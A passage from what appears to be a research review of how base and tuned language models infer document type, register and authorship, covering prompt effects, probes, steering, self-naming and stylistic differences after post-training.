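Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned base models with up to 52 billion parameters into assistants with a 4,600-word prompt. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. A user's request followed these conversations, and the model wrote the assistant's reply.

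To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply the model favoured. The prompt improved the results, especially in larger models. It helped even on questions about harmful behaviour, although the assistant never refuses a harmful request in the prompt's fourteen conversations. The model therefore had no refusals to copy, but it could have inferred what kind of speaker the assistant was and predicted how such a speaker would respond to a dangerous request.

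When people compared the models' replies, a prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of that comparison because those models would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

A prompt also differs from training on the same text because it is evidence about the current document, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about documents in general. Given the numbers 1 to 63 in a prompt, a model assigns a high probability to 64 coming next. If developers fine-tune it on that list instead, it doesn't assign a high probability to a new document beginning with 64, though it will continue the count if a prompt starts one.

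Askell and colleagues then made the prompt's effect permanent by fine-tuning the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it had given with it. Raters preferred the prompted model over the fine-tuned one only about 53% of the time. This kind of training targets only what the base model could already do in the right document, so it comes close to pure reweighting.

Example conversations are only one way to set up a document. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that examples often help a model locate a task it already knows but teach it very little. They tested this on French-to-English translation with Curie, a version of GPT-3 with about 13 billion parameters. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

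| Prompt format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The format from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and the phrase, then "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | – | – |

With OpenAI's format and no examples, the model often wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. The score of 18.7 reflects wrong guesses about the document as well as weak translation. Adding one example to the second format lowered the score, because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story and borrowed from its content. With ten examples, the text looked more like a list of separate items, and the score recovered.

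Reynolds and McDonell concluded that a good prompt must be consistent with the desired continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this means choosing text with a high likelihood ratio, which is text much more likely to come before the desired continuation than before the unwanted ones. On Curie, the master translator prompt did no better than the plain labels, so praising the translator's skill probably mattered less than making clear that a translation came next. But this was a single task, and the two formats differ in several ways.

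Later work on newer base models is less systematic. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) got the base version of Llama 2 to chat by retrieving sample conversations similar to each request. Marks and colleagues show the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing a story about a man whose ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the continuation, he gives her a lukewarm recommendation. That outcome depends on his motives, but it is one sample, with no second prompt for comparison.

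### Buggy code before the task

Codex was a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on public code. Because that training also consisted of predicting the next token, this report counts Codex as a base model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of whether Codex would write worse code when its prompt contained buggy code. Each prompt contained three solved programming problems followed by a new one. The solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with mistakes such as counting one step too far.

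Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, even if a comment in the prompt told it to write correct code whatever came before. The gap grew with model size.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to imitation, since buggy code in the training data is more likely than other code to precede further bugs. Larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after the buggy examples. A larger model can be better both at programming and at telling careless programmers from careful ones, so its scores after buggy and correct examples can both rise while the gap between them widens. The comment may have been weaker evidence than the buggy examples, because a programmer who has just made three mistakes is likely to make more even when asked not to.

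Another explanation is that strange input confused the model. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because they had chosen types of bugs that are common in public code.

Several later studies sound like replications but test something else:

- *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had four base models finish functions whose first part already contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of working programs fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. In some cases the models' usual completions stayed the same and no longer worked after the altered code. A model that had inferred a careless programmer would have changed what it wrote.
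- Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave base and tuned models the code that came just before a known bug in real Java projects. The models produced correct and buggy lines about equally often. On average, 44% of the bugs were identical to the original one, and for GPT-4o, a tuned model, the figure was 83%. Exact matches suggest that the models had memorised those files.
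- *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) also points to memory. Code models reproduced bugs more often than fixes, especially if their training data had contained only the buggy version.

Unlike the Codex test, none of the three keeps the task fixed while varying the quality of the unrelated code before it. Repeating that comparison on a current base model would show whether the effect persists after five years of larger models and more carefully filtered code.

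### Inferring who wrote a text

Ending a prompt with an unfinished byline makes identifying the author a next-token prediction task. In one informal test, the base version of GPT-4 received a comment from an online forum, followed by the words "comment by". It assigned the correct name a probability of about 92% for a comment by a prolific pseudonymous blogger, and about 6% for a comment by someone else on the same page.

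The second result may be almost as impressive as the first, because some names are much more common in bylines than others. If the blogger's name would have had a probability of 1% without the comment, and the other name 0.01%, then the first comment multiplied the odds of the right name by about 1,100, and the second by about 640. The test didn't measure these starting probabilities, and it covered only two comments.

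The large-scale evidence comes from tuned models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 did best.

| Texts | Correct author named |
|---|---|
| Anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | 55% |
| Recent Reddit comments | 31% |
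| Recent Reddit comments by the most active users | 69% |
| Recent public peer reviews that cite the reviewer's own work | 80% |
| Recent public peer reviews that don't | 17% |

A random guess from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would be right less than 0.03% of the time. The conference reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised them.

Topic explains a good part of this success. Desai and colleagues gave another tuned model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords describing a new research paper and asked which researchers work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers, and for 53% when it had the title and abstract. When it had the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded for 76%. Wording also matters. Accuracy in two other tests fell from about 41% to about 15% when a model reworded a set of private peer reviews to disguise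 their style but keep their content.

Accuracy also depended on how familiar the writer was to the model. Claude Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but among reviews by those it rated as most familiar, it identified who wrote 76%. Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this, since it is hard to estimate the likelihood of a text given its author without having seen the author's other writing.

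These figures don't carry over directly to base models. The tuned models could reason at length before answering, and on 19 Reddit accounts that Claude Fable 5.2 had little information about, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 44%. A base model has to assign probabilities to the next token without reasoning first. It may still use partial information about an author, such as a profession or native language, that isn't enough to name them.

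Models can badly misjudge such traits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study in which six frontier models got an author's age wrong when it ran against stereotype, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Wyss and Overdorf in which models had to choose an author from a list that omitted the real one, and tended to pick someone from the real author's demographic group. A model that uses group averages will often be confidently wrong about unusual members of a group, even though it is often right about typical ones.

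Desai and colleagues also looked at dates, but only as clues to whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In about a tenth of its explanations for human-written texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. But replacing every year with 2026 in 190 documents changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than asking again did. So the explanations were a poor guide to what had influenced the answers. The experiment doesn't show how well a model can date a text that contains no years.

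### Small changes of format

Punctuation can be evidence about a text's source too. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their explanations, Opus 5.5 and other models in the study associated GPT with curly quotation marks and a missing Oxford comma, and Claude with spaces around dashes. If such details do distinguish sources, a good predictor should respond to them.

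Base models are highly sensitive to format. Reynolds and McDonell describe a prompt that asks for a translation and then gives a French passage. A line break after the passage makes an English sentence more likely to follow, and quotation marks around the passage help further, because without them the next sentence could be more of the French. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed their models' accuracy much more than their prompt of fourteen conversations did. The conversations didn't narrow the gap between formats either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a more recent base model, also scores lower on mathematics with the chat template than without it.

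Inference about document type can justify only some of this sensitivity. The line break in the translation prompt should affect the model's predictions because it changes which continuations are plausible. The order of a prompt's examples carries almost no information about the task, yet it greatly affected accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiments with artificial data. To tell useful sensitivity from a defect, researchers could count how often each format accompanies each kind of text in the training corpus and compare those counts with the changes in the model's predictions.

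### Reading activations with a linear probe

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property of the text from that list. To build one for register, researchers would run formal and informal passages through the model, save the activations h, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

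p(formal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the formal passages and low for the others. With only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, weights of 3 and 2 and a constant of −1, the sum is 2.4 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. The researchers then test the probe on passages that they didn't use to fit it.

The probe is a deliberately weak classifier. Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* that if it can recover a property from the activations, the model has presumably encoded that property there. This reasoning fails if the property correlates with another. If all the formal passages are about law and the informal ones about football, the probe may be detecting the topic instead of the formality.

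Researchers have decoded several aspects of document type from base models. *Beyond URLs*, for example, decoded topic, quality and author. *AuthBench* (2026) measures how well a model's representations distinguish authors. Representations built on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model had an error rate of 12.8% on English texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine smaller models had error rates of 15% to 23%.

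Setzu and colleagues probed for genre in a small model they had fine-tuned to recognise five medieval Latin writers. The probe is hard to interpret because three of the five appear only in the collection's letters or only in its literary works. For those three, the probe could recover the genre from the writer's identity, even if the model did not represent genre separately.

Direct evidence on register in large base models is limited. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) is the closest of these experiments, but it tested tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and decoded truth rather than register. The researchers trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions in textbook prose, then tested them on other medical facts, both in textbook prose and rewritten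 as clinical notes, plain language for patients and internet slang.

Each probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a correct answer above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Changing the register lowered the AUROC by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.03 for changing the medical specialty and 0.12 and 0.21 for switching to two other question collections. The probes' measure of truth therefore depended partly on register, but more on the dataset. The drop across registers could mean that the models represented truth differently in each register, or that they were worse at judging answers in slang and shorthand.

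### From decoding to steering

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does by changing the activations and observing the output. The usual method keeps the prompt the same and replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a scalar.

Some of the clearest results come from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Marks and colleagues describe features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were strongly active on pretraining text in which people showed those traits. When researchers added these features to a tuned model's activations, its Assistant began to show the same traits. Marks and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after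 post-training, which suggests that the features keep similar meanings.

This is causal evidence that an assistant draws on features that also represent people in ordinary text. It isn't yet a test of register, and it doesn't show that the base model uses the features to recognise a kind of document. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes using the same tool to measure what a model has inferred about an author, but this is only a plan.

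A steering test for register could use Biber's dimensions. Researchers would find a direction in a base model's activations that separates conversation from academic prose on matched topics, add it while the model continues a neutral passage, and score the output on those dimensions. If the direction represents register, contractions, questions and uses of "you" should all become more common, and nouns and long words should become rarer. If only the contractions change, the direction probably represents contractions rather than register.

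### Chatbot text and models that call themselves Claude

The range of speakers a base model can infer has changed since 2021. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 were AI-generated. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT. A recent base model has therefore had many chances to learn how particular assistants write and what they call themselves.

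One experiment tested whether style alone could lead a model to give such a name. For 1,000 everyday requests, researchers collected answers from several AI models and from people. They removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, then fine-tuned base models on each set of answers. Finally, they asked each model 22 questions about identity, eight times each, in a plain-text dialogue between "User" and "Assistant".

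| Answers used to train Olmo 3 32B Base | Replies that named the model as |
|---|---|
| None | GPT 25.6%, Claude 4.0% |
| Human-written | GPT 45.5%, Claude 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's | GPT 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | Claude 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's | Claude 54.0% |

Nothing in the training answers linked their style to the name "Claude", so the link must have come from pretraining. The theory of inference predicts this kind of effect.

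Another test supports style as the main cue. The researchers rewrote Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English with no formatting and trained three tuned models on them. The effect nearly disappeared in two of the models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's 66 percentage points remained, so that model must have responded to the content too.

The effect was stronger in base models with later training data cutoffs. Of the nine base models, all but Pythia, an older model, named GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. Clear increases appeared for Claude only in more recent models, and for Gemini only in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. More chatbot text in newer corpora would explain this pattern. But the models also differ in size and developer, and larger models in the same family tended to show stronger effects.

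Training can change what a model calls itself without changing its views. A tuned Qwen model called itself Claude in 40% of replies after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4% after training on human-written answers. The Claude-trained version still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five answers about the island, whereas Claude called its status contested. Qwen's earlier post-training may have fixed its answers about Taiwan more firmly than its name.

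The experiment is weaker evidence of what base models call themselves by default. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 named GPT far more often than Claude, and in half of its replies it named no model. The difference between 4.0% and 2.8% for Claude is about two replies out of 176, and each training condition had a single run. Even training on human-written answers raised the share of replies naming GPT by 20 percentage points, partly because the model became more likely to name any model at all.

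A base model's answers may also reflect its developer's choices. The Qwen3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen, which suggests that their pretraining data included statements about the model's identity. Addressing a question to an "Assistant" also implies a chat transcript, so these percentages show which names a base model predicts in that kind of document. The same model would be unlikely to predict an AI's name in a recipe or a court judgment.

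## Comparisons of base and tuned models' writing

If a model has inferred a text's register correctly, its continuation should use contractions, nouns and relative clauses in about the same proportions as the author would. Researchers test this by splitting a human text after about 500 words, having a model continue the first part, and comparing the result with what the author wrote next. The author's continuation is a demanding standard because it has the same writer, topic, audience and purpose as the opening.

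A five-hundred-word passage leaves little doubt about what kind of document it is, but a model may still not continue it. When Milička and colleagues gave tuned models a passage without instructions, the models tended to answer its questions, summarise it or rate it. The researchers therefore added an instruction to continue in the same style, which base models did not need.

### Llama 3 before and after post-training

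Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only as tuned models. They started with 12,000 texts from a large corpus of American English. That corpus leaves out ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons, which could distort counts of grammatical features, so they built a second collection of 12,000 texts from academic articles, news, old fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. They used software to count 66 of Biber's features in every continuation the models wrote.

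The table gives some rates from the second collection. The models' figures are percentages of the human rate.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clauses ("Smiling, she left") | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nominalizations ("development") | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Pairs such as "nouns and verbs" | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
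| Passives that name no agent | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |
| "Because" | 1.5 | 105% | 38% | 20% |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 129% | 139% | 60% |
| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 127% | 108% | 62% |

The 70B base model's rate differs from the human rate by more than a factor of 1.5 on only five of the 66 features, compared with about 17 for its tuned version and about 39 for GPT-4o. The base model is closer than its tuned version to the human rate on 40 features and farther from it on 21, with little difference between the two on the rest. The 70B models were about as far from the human rates as the 8B models.

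Comparing the tuned model with its base version, as well as with people, helps separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Tuned Llama uses too many contractions, but so does the base model, so post-training had little to do with it. The base model used participial clauses and nominalizations at nearly human rates, however, so the tuned model's overuse of them points to post-training. Reinhart and colleagues also describe "house styles". Llama underuses words such as "barely" and "nearly", while GPT-4o overuses them. The 70B base model already used these words at only 73% of the human rate, so part of Llama's house style predates its post-training.

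The base models' texts also differ from human texts in ways that averages don't show. A linear classifier, tested on the collection it hadn't trained on, could tell the 70B base model's text from human text about 74% of the time, compared with about 90% for the tuned version and 95% for GPT-4o. But a random forest, which can also use combinations of features, was right at least 89% of the time for every model, including the base models. A base model may, for example, write some texts with far too many questions and others with far too few, so that its average is still close to the human one.

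Vocabulary differs in a similar way. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often. The tuned 70B Llama overused "unease", "palpable" and "camaraderie". The base models' most overused words included "Deborah", "Rambo" and "bananas", which seem to come from a few repetitive texts rather than a habit of style.

Tuned models from different companies also seem to share habits. Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on a separate set of scientific abstracts, some real and some written by GPT-3.5. The classifier trained to recognise GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, and the one trained on the tuned 70B Llama was right 68% of the time. Those trained on base Llama did no better than chance. One small example of a shared habit is the phrase "a testament to the". Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, found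 it 163 times per million words in a collection of mostly tuned models' text, but rarely or never in base models' output and never in the human corpus they had started from. They suggest that developers spread such phrases by training models on one another's output.

### Sixteen models in two languages

Because human texts also shift as they go on, Milička and colleagues used the difference between the two parts of each human text as the yardstick in their benchmark. For each of Biber's dimensions, a model's score is

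average of (author's second part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (author's second part − author's first part).

They combined the scores for all the dimensions into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.

These scores can look alarming because the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose the two parts of a human text typically differ by 11 points on some dimension. With 500 texts, the standard error is 11/√500, or about 0.5. A model that is 5 points off on average then scores about 10, even though its shift is less than half the usual difference between two parts of the same text.

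The researchers tested 16 models on 500 samples of contemporary British English and 676 samples of Czech. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the study, did especially well on Dimension 3, where most models did badly. Milička and colleagues think this may be partly because its training data predates the spread of text by other language models.

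Most of the other models wrote text that was more informational than the original and referred to things more explicitly. There is some doubt about the direction of the shift in explicitness because the study's labels for Dimension 3 are reversed, but Reinhart's rates support it, since tuned models used more nominalizations and fewer adverbs of time. There was little change in how narrative the text was.

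One example of such a shift comes from a memoir in the sample. Its author recalls saying "Hope so!" whenever she lacked confidence. Base Llama continued in the same plain, self-doubting manner, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving" and introduced a husband who had caught the virus.

The tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B failed completely on some texts. Its continuations of these all scored about −30 on Dimension 1, although the originals' scores were spread out. Academic prose averages about −15, so these continuations were far more informational than a typical academic article. If post-training had only made one ordinary human register more likely, they should have scored near that register's average. Single human texts also vary widely, so a few extreme continuations can't rule out such reweighting, but they don't look like a switch to academic prose.

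Milička and colleagues compared the text-completion and chat versions of GPT-3.5 to see which genres were worst affected. Press and academic texts stayed much the same on the first two dimensions, while humour, mystery, romance and general fiction shifted. This is weaker evidence about post-training than it seems, because the completion version had also been instruction-tuned.

No base model worked well enough in Czech to allow a comparison. Neither version of Llama 3.1 gave usable continuations, and davinci-002 either looped or produced what Milička and colleagues liken to nonsense poetry. Even the best Czech score, nearly 40 for Claude 3 Opus, was almost as bad as the worst English results. The Czech analysis uses more texts and eight dimensions instead of six, which raises scores, but these differences together would account for an increase of only about a third. A base model's ability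 to continue a document in its own style therefore depends on how much of the language it has seen, and good results in English may not hold in other languages.

### Describing a situation instead of showing a sample

The continuation design gives the model a sample of the register it has to produce. Nieth and colleagues object that a model can do well by continuing the patterns in that sample, so their prompts described the situation instead. For a conversation, the prompt contained details such as who was speaking and the topic. For an academic paper it contained the abstract, and for a news article a one-sentence summary. The model had to infer what language suited the situation.

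A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. To continue a sample, it has to pick up the proportions in the text and keep to them. To work from a description, it has to know the proportions already, and it also has to switch from the register of the request, a polite instruction to an assistant, to that of two friends talking over dinner. In terms of the mixture formula, 500 words of a real conversation put almost all the weight on one document type, while a description inside a chat template leaves substantial weight on a transcript with an assistant.

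Nieth and colleagues tested seven tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families and left out base models, which tend not to follow instructions. A researcher could still test a base model by putting the same details in a transcript header, with the date and the speakers' names and ages, and then adding the first speaker's name followed by a colon. Without such a test, the study can't establish whether post-training caused the differences they found.

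Their measure compares whole collections of texts, using all 67 of Biber's features. It relies on a similarity k that is 1 for two texts with identical features and falls towards 0 as they differ:

MMD² = average k between human texts + average k between model texts − 2 × average k between human and model texts.

This measure is zero if the two collections have the same distribution. Unlike a comparison of averages, it also detects a lack of variety. For example, if two human texts score −1 and +1 on a single feature and two model texts both score 0, the averages are equal, but with k = exp(−distance²/2) the measure is 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35.

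Two samples of 600 human texts from the same register were nearly always within 0.0025 of each other. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in all five registers. All the models wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones, and their distance from human texts, relative to the human baseline, was many times larger in conversation than in how-to articles. The Qwen models came closest to human texts in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. The models' texts varied less than human texts in every register except conversation, where they varied more.

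### The registers that tuned models miss

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used 600 of Reinhart's openings to measure how easily software can pick out the human continuation. One method chose the continuation whose style was closer to the opening, and the other asked GPT-4o. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Register | Style comparison, against GPT-4o | Style comparison, against tuned Llama | GPT-4o judging its own text | GPT-4o judging tuned Llama |
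|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 100% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| Scripts | 95% | 88% | 68% | 91% |
| Blogs | 85% | 85% | 69% | 95% |
| News | 84% | 88% | 67% | 85% |
| Fiction | 70% | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 55% | 73% | 87% |

Tuned models' text is easy to identify by style alone in speech, but almost impossible to identify in academic prose. This agrees with the results for conversation above and is to be expected, since tuned models lean towards dense, noun-heavy writing, which stands out in a podcast much more than in a journal article.

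The results for fiction are less clear. GPT-4o identified the human continuation almost every time, but the style comparison often failed, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to plot or content. On podcasts, it mistook its own text for the human continuation two times out of three, which is worse than chance. The hardest register therefore depends partly on what the test measures.

### Less variety

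A model's texts can also match human writing on average but resemble each other too much. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* by comparing the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions by six base models from 2023 and six tuned models from the following generation, including Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Each model received the headline and the paragraph's first three words.

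The researchers used a computer grammar of English to sort every construction and word into detailed types, such as verbs of reporting that take a clause. They then measured variety as the entropy of these types rather than of next tokens. The real articles hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Journalists used the widest variety of constructions, followed by the base models and then the tuned ones. The base models used a wider variety of word types than even the journalists, and the tuned models had lost much of that variety.

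The newer models also wrote long, regular sentences. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, as did 35–39% of the base models' sentences but only 1–4% of the tuned models'. Model size can't explain the difference, because short sentences fell from 38% in the base version of Mistral to 4% in the tuned version, and both have 7 billion parameters.

The tuned models named fewer people, places and dates, and GPT-4o hardly ever quoted anyone. Gude and colleagues suspect that this comes from training against made-up facts. A model given only the headline has to invent any quotation from a senator. A base model does so because a news report would contain a quotation at that point, while training for truthfulness would discourage an assistant from doing the same. Some of the lost variety would then result from that training rather than from a failure to recognise news.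 This can't be the whole explanation, because Milička's prompt allowed the continuation to be factually incorrect, and most tuned models still shifted.

In dialogue, tuned models stay closer than base models to what the other person just said. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions. The base models' replies were already closer in meaning to the previous turn than people's replies were, and tuning made that gap roughly two to four times as large. Tuning did not consistently change the overlap in words.

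Studies of AI writing in general also find less variety. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more than language models do. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning intact. These findings don't include a base model for comparison, so they don't show what post-training contributed.

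### Differences besides the training

In the continuation studies, only the tuned models received an instruction, so the studies compare combinations of a model and a prompt. The prompt alone can have a large effect. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice with the same parameters, once with their short instruction and once with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The long prompt changed the style of all kinds of text, making the output more like that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than that of GPT-3.5 with the short prompt. Telling the model that it is ChatGPT seems to have made it write more like ChatGPT, even when its task was to continue a novel.

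Flaws in the instructions may also have affected the results. Milička's instructions were to write at least 5,000 words, but the software cut the newer models off after about 3,500. Tuned Llama 3.1 405B averaged about 1,650 words per text and the base version about 900. Human texts become slightly more informational as they go on, so the extra length could account for a little of the tuned model's shift. In Gude's study, only the tuned models were told to write as a professional journalist and to produce one paragraph of two or three sentences, which could easily discourage short sentences.

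That study also can't separate the effect of post-training from everything else that changed between 2023 and 2025. The matched pairs of Llama models don't have this problem and still differ, so they are the best evidence that post-training itself changes style. But those models date from 2024. Newer base models were trained on far more text written by assistants and may start out closer to the tuned style.

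Sampling settings can also affect these comparisons. Gude and colleagues restricted every model to its more probable tokens, which tends to reduce variety, so their models may be capable of more variety than they showed. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, had no consistent effect on Biber's dimensions in Milička's benchmark.

Reinhart and colleagues discarded an opening if any of the six models gave an unusable reply, which removed 31% of their second collection and 20% of the first. The comparison between models is still fair because all of them continued the same texts, but the results may not hold for the kinds of text that were removed. A base model might also have memorized how old novels continue. However, the first collection contains modern texts and gave similar results, so memorization is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

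### Whether prompting restores the range

A tuned model that writes too formally by default may still be able to write informally. If so, post-training has mainly reweighted document types.

Some evidence supports this. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) imitated social media posts using increasingly elaborate set-ups and trained a classifier to detect the imitations. The best set-ups lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 10%, and by as much as 15–20% in some cases. Tuned models improved the most, and the differences between models shrank. But part of the tuned models' improvement came from further fine-tuning, not prompting. Adding a description of the persona to imitate either made almost no difference or made the text slightly easier to detect.

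Showing a model examples of human writing worked better than describing a person, but not reliably. In Nieth's experiments, adding up to three human texts to the prompt brought Llama 3.1 8B's writing much closer to human fiction and news. Most other combinations of model and register improved only a little, and none reached the human range. For conversation, Llama 3.1 8B did better with one example than with two or three.

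A model has even more evidence of the register when it edits, because it is given the whole text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked for minimal edits still increased the use of adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. People who revised text typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Uncertainty about the register is a poor explanation for the models' changes, because they could see the author's style and were asked to keep most of it.

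Prompting therefore recovers some of the range, but no prompt in these studies recovers all of it. This doesn't show that the rest is gone, because the researchers tried only a few prompts and usually took one continuation per text. On average, a tuned model that writes like the original author once in fifty attempts would look almost the same as one that never does. Researchers could distinguish the two by drawing many continuations of each opening, or by measuring the probability the tuned model gives to the author's actual words.

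## Experiments that switch the chat template on and off

Comparisons of base and tuned models usually mix the effect of training with the effect of the chat template, because only the tuned models are given the template. Researchers can separate the two effects because a tuned model will also continue plain text. They give the same prompts to the base model in plain text, to the tuned model in plain text, and to the tuned model inside its template. The first two conditions differ only in the model's parameters, and the last two only in the format of the prompt.

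If post-training only added a document type tied to the template's special tokens, its effects should disappear in plain text, but if it changed how the model continues text in general, they should remain. This design doesn't test the base model with the template, so it can't show whether the template would have had the same effect before post-training. Plain text is also unusual input for a tuned model, and some of the model's behavior there may be a result of the unfamiliar format.

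### Disclaimers in three conditions

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) applied this design to eight pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" or a claim of experience such as "I feel".

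| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience | Self-reference (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
| Tuned model, template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

The new parameters raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points, and the template raised it by another 17. More than half of the increase therefore occurs without the template, so these disclaimers can't be limited to a type of document that needs the special tokens.

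Claims of experience, by contrast, became almost three times as common with the new parameters, then nearly vanished when the template was added. Removing the template therefore doesn't turn a tuned model back into its base model. Post-training may make any speaker in the text more likely to be a machine, with only the template indicating which machine. Without the template, Gemma 2 9B wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", which could describe a robot in a short story.

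Maczan also looked for the disclaimers in the activations of three tuned models. Maczan computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for answers without a disclaimer from the average for answers with one, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at a middle layer at every generated token. The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
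|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

With the direction added, all three models disclaimed in plain text at least as often as they normally did inside the template. The template could still work in some other way, because a direction built from disclaiming answers should produce disclaimers regardless of how the template does. The match also depends on the steering strength. Half the strength had almost no effect, and 1.5 times the strength broke 15% of the answers. For Qwen, subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered the rate by 10 points, but a random direction of the same length lowered it by 25, so the subtraction result is not evidence of anything.

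The template also affects text that has nothing to do with the model itself. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers called time a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that some of the variety tuned models seem to have lost is still available without the template.

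### Where the disclaimers come from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Kristina Šekrst traced such statements back through training. She tested 66 pretraining checkpoints, 34 from Pythia-410M and 32 from OLMo 2 1B, along with OLMo's three released post-training stages. Only Pythia's corpus predates chatbots, so she predicted that OLMo would pick up the standard disclaimers during pretraining.

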